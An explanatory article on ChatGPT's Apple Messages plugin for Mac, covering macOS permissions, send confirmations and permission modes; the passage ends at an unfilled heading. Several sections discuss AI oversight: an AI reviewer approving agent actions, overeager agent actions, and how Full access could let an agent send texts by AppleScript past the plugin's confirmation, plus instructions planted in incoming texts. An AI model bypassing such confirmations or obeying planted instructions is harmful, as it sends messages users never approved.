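# ChatGPT's Apple Messages Plugin for Mac

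## What did OpenAI add to ChatGPT for Mac in August 2026?

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI released the Apple Messages plugin, an add-on for its AI assistant, ChatGPT. The plugin lets the ChatGPT desktop app on a Mac search and summarise the user's text conversations, and draft and send replies through Messages, Apple's texting app. Before then, people who wanted ChatGPT's help with a text conversation usually copied it across by hand, as Sataua noted in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (2026), an article for Fortune. The plugin is OpenAI's product, not Apple's. OpenAI told Sataua that it uses existing macOS capabilities, which the user must unlock by granting several permissions, rather than a new interface that Apple built for ChatGPT.

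OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* lists the plugin as one of five items for that day and links to a guide. OpenAI wrote that on Apple silicon Macs the plugin can "read and search iMessage, SMS, and RCS conversations" and "prepare or send messages ...". According to the entry, ChatGPT by default asks the user to approve the message and its recipients before sending.

OpenAI's post on X began, "Everyday conversations just got easier", according to the technology site Thurrott. Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages* describes the demonstration included with the post. A user asks ChatGPT to look for conversations they missed the day before, then has it write and send a reply.

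### Messages, the desktop app and plugins

Messages carries three kinds of text. iMessage is Apple's own service, which works between Apple devices and uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices in a conversation can decrypt its messages. SMS (Short Message Service) is the phone carriers' old standard and works on practically any mobile phone. RCS (Rich Communication Services) is the carrier standard now replacing SMS. The law firm Holland & Hart calls it "the modern successor to SMS" in *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, a short commentary on the plugin.

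The plugin covers all three, so the common press description of ChatGPT reading "iMessages" is too narrow. A delivery notice or a bank login code, for example, usually arrives by SMS and appears in the same app as the family group chat.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT for Mac the ability to read from coding apps on 14 November 2024. It added support for Apple Notes and Notion that December and the ability to edit code in March 2025, according to its *ChatGPT MacOS app release notes*. Messages is not on the list of apps that this older feature supports.

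The app that runs the plugin is newer. OpenAI launched it on 9 July 2026, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes record, and it puts three modes under one roof:

- Chat is the familiar ChatGPT, for questions and conversation.
- ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced the same day, is an agent, meaning a system that carries a task through many steps instead of answering once. It works across files and connected apps and produces things like reports and spreadsheets.
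- Codex is OpenAI's agent for writing and debugging software.

Users choose ChatGPT or Codex from a menu, and a toggle within ChatGPT switches between Chat and Work. Codex keeps a separate history. People who never moved to the new app may still have the old one, now called ChatGPT Classic. It still gets bug fixes and model updates, but it does not include Work or Codex, so it cannot run the Messages plugin.

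The plugin also appeared in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which could already work with Messages, though more clumsily. OpenAI's *Complete tasks from messages*, a recipe that predates the plugin, describes how Codex opens a single Messages thread, works out what the other person is asking for, does it, and drafts a reply in the same thread. Codex does this with Computer Use, a feature that lets it look at the screen and click and type in other programs as a person would. OpenAI warned users to treat a thread as read once Codex had opened it. OpenAI's *Computer Use* generally recommends a dedicated plugin, where one exists, for accessing data and for repeated operations. In August, ChatGPT got a purpose-made tool that can search across conversations, and OpenAI offered it to people who have no interest in code.

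OpenAI uses "plugin" for a package built around a task and "app" for the link to a service. According to *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can include "skills", which are written instructions for a type of task; "connected apps", which link ChatGPT to an outside service such as Slack or Google Drive; templates for administrators; and "extensions", which add things like forms or interactive views. Many plugins involve signing in to an online account. The Messages plugin instead works with a program on the user's own Mac, so much about it depends on that computer.

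### What the plugin can do

To set up the plugin, the user opens the Plugins section of the desktop app, finds Apple Messages under the Public heading, installs it and grants the macOS permissions. The user then opens a chat in Work or Codex and asks for something in ordinary language. ChatGPT selects from the installed plugins when one seems relevant, and the user can also choose one by typing @ and its name.

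Nearly everything in the announcements falls under four functions. ChatGPT can search old conversations for details such as an address someone sent in the spring. It can summarise a thread, which is most useful for a group chat that continued while the user was away. It can draft a reply without sending it. It can also send a text through the Messages app, like any other text from the user. A screenshot in iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI ChatGPT Adds Apple Messages Plugin for Mac Users* (2026) shows the confirmation box for sending a message to "Book Club", with the drafted text, about 13 September at 6pm, and a Continue button.

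OpenAI also suggests four prompts to try, which MacRumors lists in *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac*. They require quite different amounts of access.

The first tells ChatGPT to check the user's calendar and reply to a named person with a few free times for dinner next week. It is the only one of the four that sends a text to someone else. It also requires access to the user's calendar, which the Messages plugin doesn't provide (OpenAI has a separate plugin for Google Calendar, for instance).

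"Suggest follow ups from yesterday in messages" is a more modest request. ChatGPT searches one day's conversations for loose ends, such as a question the user never answered or a promise to send a document, and lists them for the user to act on or ignore. OpenAI showed something close to this in its demonstration.

The third prompt, "Find birthdays in @messages and add them to my calendar", probably requires the most reading. People rarely text their date of birth, so ChatGPT usually has to infer it from when others sent birthday wishes, which could be in any conversation from any year. If it gets a date wrong, the error appears in the user's own calendar and is easy to fix.

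The last one is "Find potential spam messages I can delete". ChatGPT searches for texts that look like junk and reports what it found.

In all four, the user asks and ChatGPT then looks; none begins with an incoming text. Five days later, on 25 August, OpenAI added a way for outside events to start a task in Work. The events it listed were new Gmail messages, Slack channel messages and activity on GitHub, the code-hosting site. They did not include a text arriving in Messages.

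### Where it works

OpenAI includes the plugin only in the Apple silicon build of the desktop app, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026). Apple silicon is Apple's own line of processors, which began to replace Intel's in Macs in late 2020. Most of the plugin's other limits follow from its restriction to the Apple silicon build.

| Where | Does it work? | Why |
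|---|---|---|
| Work, in the desktop app on an Apple silicon Mac | Yes | Supported mode |
| Codex, in the same app | Yes | Supported mode |
| Chat, in the same app | No | OpenAI restricts the plugin to Work and Codex |
| Macs with Intel processors | No | Only the Apple silicon build has the plugin |
| The desktop app on Windows or Linux | No | Apple makes no Messages app for either |
| ChatGPT on the web or on a phone | No | The plugin needs the Mac app |
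| The Codex command-line tool, and the Codex extension for code editors (IDEs) | No | Both are separate from the desktop app |

The row for Chat is the one most likely to confuse people. Somebody who installs the plugin, opens an ordinary chat and asks about last night's texts won't get an answer until they switch the toggle to Work. The plugin is available in two places, Work and Codex, both inside the desktop app. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* describes it as available in the desktop app "as well as" in Work and Codex, as though these were three separate places.

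iClarified reports that the plugin comes with all plans, and MacRumors says it is open to every ChatGPT user with an Apple silicon Mac. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* explains that Work is limited to eligible paid plans on the web and on phones. Someone on the free plan who sees no Work option in a browser can still use the Messages plugin on a Mac. Work follows the same usage structure as Codex, so heavy users can expect to reach their plan's limits.

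In the business version of the release note, OpenAI adds that administrators can disable the Apple Messages plugin through the existing Computer Use control. The plugin therefore probably won't work for employees whose company has already turned Computer Use off.

People can open some desktop Codex chats from the Remote tab of the ChatGPT phone app. These could in principle include a chat that uses Messages, although OpenAI does not mention Messages when describing the feature, and the work would still run on the Mac. On 31 August, OpenAI also gave ChatGPT's mobile users a way to make sticker packs and add them to iMessage. This is a separate feature and does not give ChatGPT access to anyone's conversations.

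Users cannot text ChatGPT through the plugin, according to iClarified, which cites OpenAI's guide. ChatGPT does not appear as a contact in Messages, and a person away from their Mac cannot send it an instruction by iMessage for the Mac to carry out. Users make requests in the desktop app, and ChatGPT uses Messages only to look things up and send messages.

### Does it delete messages?

OpenAI's release note lists what the plugin can do as "read", "search", "prepare" and "send", and the post on X adds only catching up on conversations. Some reports said the plugin could also delete messages, but nothing OpenAI published at launch supports that.

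ChatGPT finds potential spam, but the user has to delete it in Messages. The mistaken idea that ChatGPT deletes messages itself likely comes from a quick reading of the fourth suggested prompt, "Find potential spam messages I can delete," where "I" refers to the user.

The two-sentence release note does not mention deletion, but it is not a full specification, so the omission does not prove that the plugin can't delete messages. Computer Use, a separate feature that operates programs through their buttons and menus, might be able to delete a conversation, but OpenAI has not advertised it for that purpose. Anyone who wants to clear out years of junk texts should expect to get a list from ChatGPT and then delete the messages themselves.

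## How does ChatGPT read and send texts on a Mac?

Apple gives outside developers no official interface for searching a person's texts, so the plugin relies on existing macOS tools. According to Outlook Business, OpenAI told Bloomberg that these tools include AppleScript and Accessibility and that the integration runs locally on the Mac. AppleScript, Apple's scripting language, lets one program give commands to another. Accessibility exists mainly for screen readers and similar aids. A program with access to it can read the text in another app's windows and press its buttons.

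OpenAI has published little more than that about the mechanism. It has not said which file ChatGPT opens to find an old text, or which tasks use AppleScript and which use Accessibility. The permissions the plugin needs are a strong clue, though, and developers of several similar tools have explained how theirs work.

The Next Web explained in *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* that OpenAI did not need Apple's cooperation, because the message history is stored on the Mac's own disk and macOS lets an app with the right permissions read it. Any Mac app can do the same if the user agrees. The Daily Wire wrote that OpenAI "appears to have worked around restrictions" on direct access to iMessage, but nothing in the published accounts points to a bypass.

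### The message history is a file

Messages stores its history in chat.db, a database file in the user's Library folder. The file uses SQLite, a common format that many programs can read. The Mac has already decrypted the iMessages in it, so a program that can open chat.db doesn't need to decrypt them or have Messages running.

macOS does guard the file. AiMessage's *Permissions*, part of the manual for a Mac app that does a similar job, explains that any attempt to open chat.db without Full Disk Access fails with a permission error, whatever the file's Unix permissions are. Unix permissions are the older rules about which user of a computer may open which file. In other words, it isn't enough that the owner of the texts is the one running the program. The owner also has to have approved that particular program in System Settings.

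AiMessage uses Full Disk Access to read chat.db, the Mac's Messages database, and sends texts through AppleScript. OpenClaw's *iMessage*, the documentation for an open-source AI agent's texting feature, also describes using Full Disk Access to read the database and Automation permission to send texts. Anthropic describes the same setup for its own iMessage plugin.

OpenAI has not said that ChatGPT opens chat.db, but it very likely does. Bloomberg reports that users see a notice during setup that ChatGPT will access the message history stored on the Mac. Reading chat.db requires Full Disk Access. AppleScript alone can't do the reading, because its Messages commands can send texts but not retrieve old ones.

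If ChatGPT does read the file, it can only find messages that are on that Mac. SMS and RCS messages reach a Mac through the owner's iPhone, so if the owner never set that up, the plugin may not find bank codes or texts from friends who use Android.

The plugin also probably leaves unread threads unread, unlike Codex's older method with Computer Use. Looking up rows in a database does not mark messages as read, and OpenClaw's documentation lists read receipts among the features that need much deeper access to Messages. OpenAI has not confirmed this for its plugin, so anyone who relies on the unread badge may want to test it on an unimportant thread first.

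### Full Disk Access

macOS handles all these permissions through a system called Transparency, Consent and Control, or TCC. According to *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024), TCC manages which apps a user has allowed to access sensitive things such as the camera, the user's location, photos, contacts and certain folders. Most people know it from the dialog boxes that begin with an app's name and "would like to access". TCC has enforced this consent for files since macOS 10.15, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*.

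Full Disk Access is the broadest of TCC's file permissions. Apple defines it as access to all files on the computer, including data from Mail, Messages, Safari, Home and Time Machine backups, and certain administrative settings. Apple's *Mac User Guide* also lists system configuration files, which an app might change to make the Mac perform certain functions.

The plugin needs only one of the folders this permission covers, but macOS has no narrower permission for message history alone. Similar tools need at least as much access. A user who wants ChatGPT to look up a dinner plan in their messages therefore has to give the app access to their email and browsing history too.

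Proton, a privacy company, argues that no technical safeguard on the Mac stops ChatGPT from using the data outside Messages that it can access. It says users have to keep trusting OpenAI to stay within Messages, because a later update could use the same access for more without a new prompt. Proton sells a rival assistant, but its description of macOS is correct, and it applies equally to a backup program with the same access. Proton does not report that ChatGPT has read anyone's mail this way, and it says the permission doesn't mean ChatGPT automatically reads or uploads everything on the computer.

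OpenAI also sets its own limits, which are separate from macOS permissions. In Codex, the approvals for reading files, editing them and running commands depend on each task's settings. OpenAI writes and enforces these limits, and macOS does not check them. They matter more in this app than they would in a small texting tool because macOS gives its permission to the whole ChatGPT app, which also contains an agent that runs commands and edits files.

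Security auditors tend to be strict about Full Disk Access. Tenable's *2.6.2.1 Audit Full Disk Access for Applications*, an item from a checklist for securing Macs, reserves it for verified developers with a legitimate operational need, such as security monitoring or system management. Using a chatbot to look up restaurant names is quite different from those examples.

Apple also makes Full Disk Access slightly awkward to grant. When an app first tries to open the Documents folder, macOS shows a box with an Allow button. Full Disk Access has no such box, as Fileside (2024), the maker of a Mac file manager, points out. The user has to turn it on in System Settings.

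### Automation, Accessibility and Contacts

The plugin sends texts using Automation, the permission that lets one app control another through AppleScript. ChatGPT passes the text and the recipient to Messages, which sends it like any other text from that user.

This permission is much narrower than Full Disk Access. macOS records it for a pair of apps, the one giving commands and the one receiving them, so allowing ChatGPT to control Messages does not allow it to control Mail or Finder. OpenClaw's troubleshooting notes include such an entry, pairing a helper program with Apple's internal name for Messages. Within Messages, the permission applies regardless of who receives a text. Any check on the recipient comes from ChatGPT, which by default asks the user to approve each message.

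AppleScript can't do everything a person can do in Messages. In OpenClaw's basic mode, which uses only Full Disk Access and Automation, the agent can send text and media and read the history. To react to a message, edit or unsend one, reply within a thread or rename a group, OpenClaw has to insert its own code into Messages, and the user first has to turn off System Integrity Protection, one of the Mac's core defences. None of the reports on ChatGPT's setup mentions a step like this, so the plugin presumably has the same limits as OpenClaw's basic mode.

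Accessibility is a much broader permission that lets an app read and operate the controls of other apps, not just Messages. A program with this permission could open a bank's website in the browser and click through it, or type into a password field. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT's Computer Use plugin needs both Accessibility and Screen Recording on a Mac.

OpenAI has named Accessibility as one of the tools the Messages plugin uses but has not explained what the plugin uses it for. A likely guess is that it fills gaps in AppleScript, for example by selecting an unnamed group chat or placing a draft in the text box.

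The Contacts permission controls access to the Mac's address book. Messages identifies people by phone number or email address, so without this permission the plugin can't match a name like "Sam" to either. The Rundown AI's *How To Connect ChatGPT to iMessage (and What It Can Do)*, a setup guide whose publisher tested the plugin, says the permission is needed to find people by name. Press reports mention access to contact "names", but the plugin also needs at least the phone numbers and email addresses to work. An address book usually also holds details such as home addresses, birthdays and the names of relatives.

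### Why the published lists differ

Articles about the plugin often list different permissions. Sataua names AppleScript, Accessibility and Full Disk Access. The Rundown AI shows a setup screen with Automation, Contacts and Full Disk Access. Engadget, citing Bloomberg, lists the on-device message history, Full Disk Access, contact names and "automation tools", while tbreak mentions only Full Disk Access and contact names.

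Most of the differences between these lists are in wording. macOS has no permission called AppleScript; the Automation setting controls it, and "automation tools" refers to the same setting. The message history in Bloomberg's list comes from a screen that ChatGPT shows during setup, and the macOS setting that allows access to it is Full Disk Access. Sataua seems to have left out Contacts, and tbreak left out Automation.

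The sources' only real disagreement is about Accessibility. OpenAI says that the plugin uses it, and Sataua reports that users must approve it during setup, but The Rundown AI's setup screen doesn't include it. MacRumors says that ChatGPT needs Full Disk Access, contact names and automation tools, and separately that the plugin uses AppleScript and Accessibility. Sataua may have merged the two lists, which would explain the discrepancy.

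It is also possible that many users had already granted the Accessibility permission. OpenAI groups the Messages plugin with Computer Use. iClarified reports that the list of conversations to which ChatGPT may always send is in the Computer Use settings, next to Messages. Anyone who had set up Computer Use before August had already given ChatGPT this permission, so macOS did not need to request it again. Alternatively, OpenAI may have changed the setup after launch, since The Rundown AI's guide is undated.

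A new user will probably need to grant ChatGPT the Full Disk Access, Automation and Contacts permissions, and the app may also request Accessibility. Privacy & Security in System Settings shows which permissions the app has, and is better evidence than any of the articles.

### One request from start to finish

The steps below follow a user who opens a chat in Work and types, "Find what I agreed with Sam and say I am ten minutes late." The Rundown AI and others have documented the approval prompts in steps 4 and 7. OpenAI has not published how the lookups and sending work, so those steps are reconstructed from the plugin's permissions and from similar tools.

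1. ChatGPT recognises that the request needs Messages. Besides typing @, OpenAI lists the plus button as a way to choose the plugin by hand. In The Rundown AI's test the plus button worked, while the slash shortcut did not bring up the plugin.

2. ChatGPT looks for Sam in Contacts and gets the phone numbers and email addresses on the card. If the user knows two Sams, ChatGPT has to ask which one or guess from who has written recently. OpenAI has not described how it chooses.

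3. ChatGPT searches chat.db for conversations that involve those numbers and addresses. There may be several, such as a direct thread, a group chat and perhaps an old thread from before Sam changed numbers.

4. ChatGPT asks for permission to read the conversation. The Rundown AI found that the user can allow it for this query only, for the rest of the ChatGPT session, or always.

5. ChatGPT reads the thread and works out what the two agreed. This is the part that needs a language model. Sam may have suggested seven o'clock, the user may have asked for half past, and Sam may have answered with a thumbs up. A keyword search would find both times and not know which one stood. Reading the file is local, but OpenAI still processes the conversation, as Freedom of the Press Foundation notes.

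6. ChatGPT writes a draft, something like "Running ten minutes late, see you at 7:40." It also has to decide where to send it. The user never said "tell Sam", and if they made the plan in a group chat, the others at the table may want to know too.

7. ChatGPT shows the draft and the recipient in a confirmation box, like the "Book Club" one in iPhone in Canada's screenshot, and waits. The user can edit the draft at this point, according to tbreak.

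8. After the user approves, ChatGPT hands the text to Messages, most likely by AppleScript. Messages sends it from the user's own account, and Sam sees an ordinary text.

The permission to read in step 4 considerably narrows the plugin's reach, though OpenAI's launch announcements didn't mention it. ChatGPT adds this permission itself, since macOS already gives the app access to the whole message history once the user turns on Full Disk Access. ChatGPT also seems to look at some data before it asks. In The Rundown AI's test, the user asked about unread messages and ChatGPT then requested access to each unread conversation, so it must already have identified which ones were unread.

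Asking permission for each conversation works well for a question about Sam, but less well for some of the prompts OpenAI suggests, like the search for birthdays. A user who tries that search will either click through many requests or allow everything, and The Rundown AI advises against allowing everything when conversations are personal or sensitive.

Errors are most likely in steps 2, 5 and 6, where ChatGPT has to interpret something. It might pick the wrong Sam, a time that the two later changed, or the group instead of the person. The box in step 7 shows the recipient and the text, so a user who reads it will catch a wrong recipient. They are less likely to notice a wrong time in "See you at 7:40" if they asked ChatGPT because they had forgotten what they agreed.

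The Rundown AI ran a simpler version of this from start to finish. Its tester asked ChatGPT to summarize unread messages and text the summary to the tester's own number. ChatGPT found two unread chats, picked out a call and a deadline, and texted the summary to "Myself (Billy)". The user's own number must be in Contacts for this to work.

### Installing and removing it

After the user installs Apple Messages from the plugin directory, ChatGPT opens the setup screen. The user clicks Allow when macOS requests permission for Contacts and Automation. To grant Full Disk Access, the user turns on the switch for ChatGPT in System Settings, under Privacy & Security > Full Disk Access. iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT can now read and send your Apple Messages on Mac* cites OpenAI as saying that the plugin cannot read Messages until the user has granted the permissions it requests.

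ChatGPT probably can't do this part for the user. When OpenAI extended Codex's computer use in May, the feature could not operate system-level admin prompts, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026).

A good way to limit the texts ChatGPT can access is to use the plugin in a separate Mac user account, signed in to a separate Apple Account. The Rundown AI tested it this way with an Apple Account for work, so the message history contained only work conversations. OpenClaw's documentation suggests a similar arrangement for its agent. This keeps personal conversations, such as a family group chat, away from ChatGPT, which is inconvenient for users who want help with them.

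Uninstalling the plugin and revoking ChatGPT's macOS permissions are separate steps. OpenAI's *Plugins*, which predates the Messages plugin, tells users to reopen the plugin in the directory and select Uninstall plugin. It also describes how to turn a plugin off without uninstalling it, by editing a configuration file and restarting Codex. Neither method should affect the macOS permissions, because macOS gave those to the ChatGPT app. A person who only uninstalls the plugin has most likely left ChatGPT with Full Disk Access.

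The user can withdraw the permissions by returning to Privacy & Security and turning off the ChatGPT switch under each heading. OpenAI has not published a list of the effects, so the ones below are inferred from what each permission does.

| Permission | What should stop working |
|---|---|
| Full Disk Access | Searching and reading texts, and any other ChatGPT task that needs protected files |
| Automation (the entry for Messages under ChatGPT) | Sending texts by AppleScript |
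| Contacts | Finding people by name |
| Accessibility | Any control of the Messages window, and Computer Use in all other apps |

Full Disk Access is the one to turn off first. Proton recommends turning it off whenever the plugin is not in use, which is sensible for someone who uses the plugin once a month but tedious for a daily user. Doing so may also disrupt other work in the app. iDownloadBlog's *How to stop specific Mac apps from accessing your files in Finder* reports that some commands failed after its writer turned off Full Disk Access for Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, and Codex users could have similar problems.

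Withdrawing a permission only affects what ChatGPT can do from then on. Texts it has already quoted or summarised stay in the ChatGPT conversations where they appeared until the user deletes those conversations.

### What an employer can control

The Computer Use control is the only way OpenAI named at launch for administrators to disable the Messages plugin. The name suggests that it also turns off Computer Use. If so, a company that lets its staff use ChatGPT in spreadsheets but doesn't want it in their texts would need a more specific control.

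Administrators may be able to block the Apple Messages plugin through OpenAI's general plugin settings. To disable a plugin, an administrator opens the list of plugins in the workspace settings, chooses the plugin and selects Disable. On Enterprise and Edu plans, administrators can set access separately for different roles, while Business administrators set it for the whole workspace. A restricted plugin can still appear in the directory with the label "Disabled by admin", so an employee who can see Apple Messages there can't necessarily use it. OpenAI has not said whether these settings work for Apple Messages as they do for other plugins, so administrators may want to try them on a test account first.

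The Next Web raised the problem of company Macs that hold both private and work messages, and noted that OpenAI had published no guidance on it for administrators. Its article seems to mistake ChatGPT Work for the enterprise version. The workspace controls apply to the company's ChatGPT workspace, so they may not restrict an employee who signs in to the same app with a personal account. A company that manages its employees' Macs can use Apple's device management to deny ChatGPT Full Disk Access, which works whichever account the employee uses.

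## When can ChatGPT send a text without asking?

Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT can send a text without asking only in a conversation where the user has given it standing permission. In other conversations, it shows the message and recipients and waits for approval. Some of the August coverage described a bug that let ChatGPT send texts without any approval. OpenAI's description of the bug suggests instead that some texts may not go out.

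### Allow once, or always

ChatGPT offers two kinds of approval. "Allow once" covers a single message, so the next text to the same person needs a new approval. "Always allow sending to this chat" lets ChatGPT send all later messages in that conversation without asking.

The standing permission to send applies to a conversation, not a person. If a user grants it for a direct thread with Sam, ChatGPT still has to ask before writing to a group that includes Sam. If the user grants it for a group, ChatGPT can write to everyone there without asking. The published descriptions don't cover what happens when somebody joins the group later. Permission to read is separate, so a user can let ChatGPT read a thread at any time and still approve each reply.

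According to iClarified, OpenAI warns that persistent approval removes the final review before a message is sent, and tells users to turn it on only when the risk is acceptable. MacRumors (2026) shortened this to a warning against granting persistent approval, which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's wording.

Persistent approval makes the most sense for texts that users send to themselves. The Rundown AI set up a routine in which ChatGPT checks project progress and Slack mentions every day at noon and texts the user a recap. The routine would be of little use to someone out at lunch if they had to approve each recap at the Mac. A bad recap does limited harm because only the user receives it. The guide recommends using a dedicated chat for these recaps, requiring approval for each text to anyone else, and running the routine once manually before relying on it.

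A thread with a partner is riskier. Someone might grant the permission to speed up "on my way" texts, forget about it, and a month later type "sort out dinner with Alex", expecting to see a draft. ChatGPT would send the text instead. In a chat with standing permission, users who only want a draft are safer saying "draft a reply". Nobody checks texts before they go out in such a chat, even if an incoming message contained instructions meant to manipulate ChatGPT.

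To withdraw the permission, the user opens Settings > Computer use, selects Manage next to Messages, and removes the chat from the "Always allowed to send" list. ChatGPT then goes back to asking before it sends each message in that chat. The user can also check the list for forgotten permissions.

OpenAI has somewhat different rules for apps that connect to an online account. Its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives sending a message as an example of an action that may need additional review, and says ChatGPT may deny a sensitive action instead of asking about it. Members of company workspaces don't get a lasting "Always allow" option for these apps. It isn't clear whether any of these rules apply to Apple Messages, whose permissions are under Computer Use. If they do, some employees won't be able to choose "Always allow sending to this chat".

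### The three permission modes

Each task in Work or Codex also has a permission mode, which controls what ChatGPT can do on the computer in general, such as edit files, run commands and use the internet. The Chinese version of OpenAI's permissions guide, *权限*, describes three modes. The table's last column comes from OpenAI's advice on the known issue discussed below.

| Mode | What ChatGPT can do without approval | Who reviews requests to do more | Confirmation before a text |
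|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Read and edit files in the task's workspace, run routine local commands | The user | Yes |
| Approve for me | The same | A second AI agent | Apparently yes |
| Full access | Edit any file on the computer, run commands with internet access | Nobody | May fail to appear |

"Ask for approval" is always available. The user has to enable the other two modes in Settings > General, under Permissions, so someone who has never opened these settings is unlikely to be using Full access. Enabling a mode adds it to the menu but doesn't select it or change existing chats.

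With "Approve for me", which the settings call Auto-review, a separate agent reviews ChatGPT's actions in place of the user. When an action would go beyond ChatGPT's workspace, the reviewer decides whether it should run and gives a reason. If the reviewer refuses, ChatGPT has to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because ChatGPT still needs approval for the same actions.

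The reviewer approves nearly every action sent to it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the workspace limits and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. A person using "Ask for approval" would have had to answer all 720 requests.

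The approval rate would be high if most requests were harmless, so the team also tested the reviewer on invented cases that it should refuse. It caught 90.3% of the cases in which the agent was overeager, for example by transferring data the user didn't mean to share or doing something irreversible. Sending a text to the wrong person is a similar kind of mistake, but the evaluation was built for a coding agent and provides little direct evidence about texts. At the time, the reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models.

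The reviewer probably can't approve texts. OpenAI recommends "Approve for me" as one of two modes to use when the confirmation for a text fails to appear, which would be strange advice if that mode removed the confirmation. The Rundown AI likewise tells readers to use one of these two modes so that ChatGPT can show the confirmation. This is good evidence, but it isn't a statement from OpenAI that the reviewer can never approve a text. A user in "Approve for me" can expect to see the usual confirmation, and can check Messages if a text goes out without one.

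An AI reviewer would also be poorly suited to this job. It can tell that a command will delete a folder but has no good way to know which of two Sams the user meant. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer considers the user's intent and approves some risky actions if the user explicitly asked for them. "Tell Sam I'm late" is an explicit request, so the reviewer might well approve the text to either Sam.

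### The known issue

OpenAI's guide to the plugin describes a known issue with Full access. If a task uses that mode or otherwise disables approval prompts, Apple Messages "may be unable to display the confirmation ...", according to iClarified. The suggested workaround is to switch to "Ask for approval" or "Approve for me".

The likely explanation is that the plugin needs the user's approval before it sends a text, while Full access stops the app from asking for approvals. OpenAI's technical documentation says that when the approval setting is "never", "there is nothing to review", meaning that no request reaches the user or the reviewer agent. If the plugin relies on the same system for its confirmation, the user never sees the question and the text stays unsent. OpenAI hasn't explained the cause, but this inference fits the statement that the confirmation is still "needed".

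Heavy Codex users who keep Full access on for programming are most likely to run into this when they ask ChatGPT to send a text. The task would probably stall or end with a reply that ChatGPT couldn't send the message.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. None of the coverage reports a fix, and The Rundown AI's undated guide still warns about it. A user can check safely by setting a task to Full access and asking ChatGPT to text the user's own number.

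### Did ChatGPT text anyone without permission?

PhoneArena interpreted the known issue in the opposite way, reporting that OpenAI admitted "certain tasks" can bypass the approval prompt and send messages without the user's permission. It also said nobody knows which tasks these are, but OpenAI's guide identifies them as tasks with Full access or with approval prompts disabled. PhoneArena doesn't describe any text that ChatGPT sent this way.

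iGeeksBlog wrote that full-access tasks "may not show the send confirmation", which is accurate but leaves open what happens to the text. ChatGPT probably doesn't send it, since in the fuller wording, the message needs the confirmation. Someone who read only the summary could reasonably suppose that it does.

The claim also appears in a public monitor of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The monitor's entry, *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent*, says that a security flaw lets ChatGPT send messages without approval. The monitor labels the entry's summary and reasoning as AI-generated, and under its disclaimer, the information should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries.

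The OECD entry classifies the flaw as an "incident" rather than a "hazard" on the grounds that it is "not merely a potential risk but an active issue". That would require at least one text sent without approval, but the entry doesn't identify one by sender, recipient or date. Its reasoning refers only to what "the article" mentions, so it adds no evidence to the press reports. Readers could easily give the claim more weight than it deserves because it appears under the OECD's name.

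There seems to be no documented case of the plugin sending an unapproved text, and security specialists who were looking for problems in the first weeks didn't report one. Sataua interviewed two of them for an article six days after launch. One, Paul Walsh, called the integration "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology", but he was objecting to a third party reading private conversations. Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, told its readers that ChatGPT asks before sending unless the user chooses automatic sending.

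Full access creates a more plausible risk, which these reports missed. In that mode, ChatGPT can run commands on the Mac without approval, and anyone who has set up the plugin has already allowed the ChatGPT app to control Messages. In principle, ChatGPT could send a text with a short AppleScript command, without using the plugin or its confirmation. Nobody has reported this happening. Trębacz and colleagues point out that OpenAI trains the model to follow its policies even in Full access, where the computer enforces no rules. Still, people who have connected their texts have a good reason to avoid Full access for everyday tasks.

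### What the confirmation can catch

The confirmation box works best for mistakes that the user can recognise from the text and the recipient alone.

The wrong tone is the easiest mistake to spot in a draft. Most people would notice at once if a text to their sister began "I hope this message finds you well". They would also notice many invented facts about themselves, such as a false claim that they replied late because work was busy. Invented facts about other people are harder to spot. If the draft says "Priya is bringing the cake", the user may have to open the thread to check whether she offered.

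Some accurate drafts are still a bad idea to send. With OpenAI's suggested dinner prompt, for example, ChatGPT might offer Thursday "after my doctor's appointment", telling a colleague about an appointment the user would rather keep private. A user who checks only for errors could miss this.

It can also be unclear who will receive a text sent to a group chat. "Book Club" may be the right group, but the user can't tell from the name that someone's new boss joined last week. The user can unsend an iMessage by hand within two minutes of sending it, but can't unsend an SMS.

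These checks only work if the user reads the box, and people who get a lot of approval requests often stop reading them. Trębacz and colleagues write that Codex users approve commands without fully understanding them because they lack expertise, have "reviewer fatigue", or both. Some switch to Full access to avoid the requests. Others set up rules that are far too broad. Inside OpenAI, a "sizable minority" had allowed every command that begins with "python", which is enough to run almost any Python program.

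This evidence is useful because the team can see how Codex users behave, but the team doesn't measure how often people approve something they would have refused on a closer look. It was also presenting Auto-review as the solution. Codex users were approving computer commands, which many people can't evaluate even when they try. Expertise matters much less for texts like "Running late, see you at eight", which anyone can understand, but fatigue could still be a problem.

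*Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a user who uses ChatGPT to update project pages in Notion, a note-taking and planning app, and approves the request every time. The user asks for ways to skip this step, such as a setting that allows bulk updates for the next 30 minutes. Skipping approval is reasonable for a status field in a planning document, which the user can change back, but it would be a worse idea for texts, because a mistaken message would already be on someone else's phone.

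Few people will send enough texts through ChatGPT to get tired of the send confirmation alone. The requests for permission to read chats are more likely to get users into the habit of approving prompts without checking them. A user who asks ChatGPT to summarise twenty unread chats and text someone the result could click through twenty read requests and then approve the text the same way. Asking for the summary first and the text in a separate request would help, because the send confirmation wouldn't follow a long run of other prompts.

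## Do the messages stay private?

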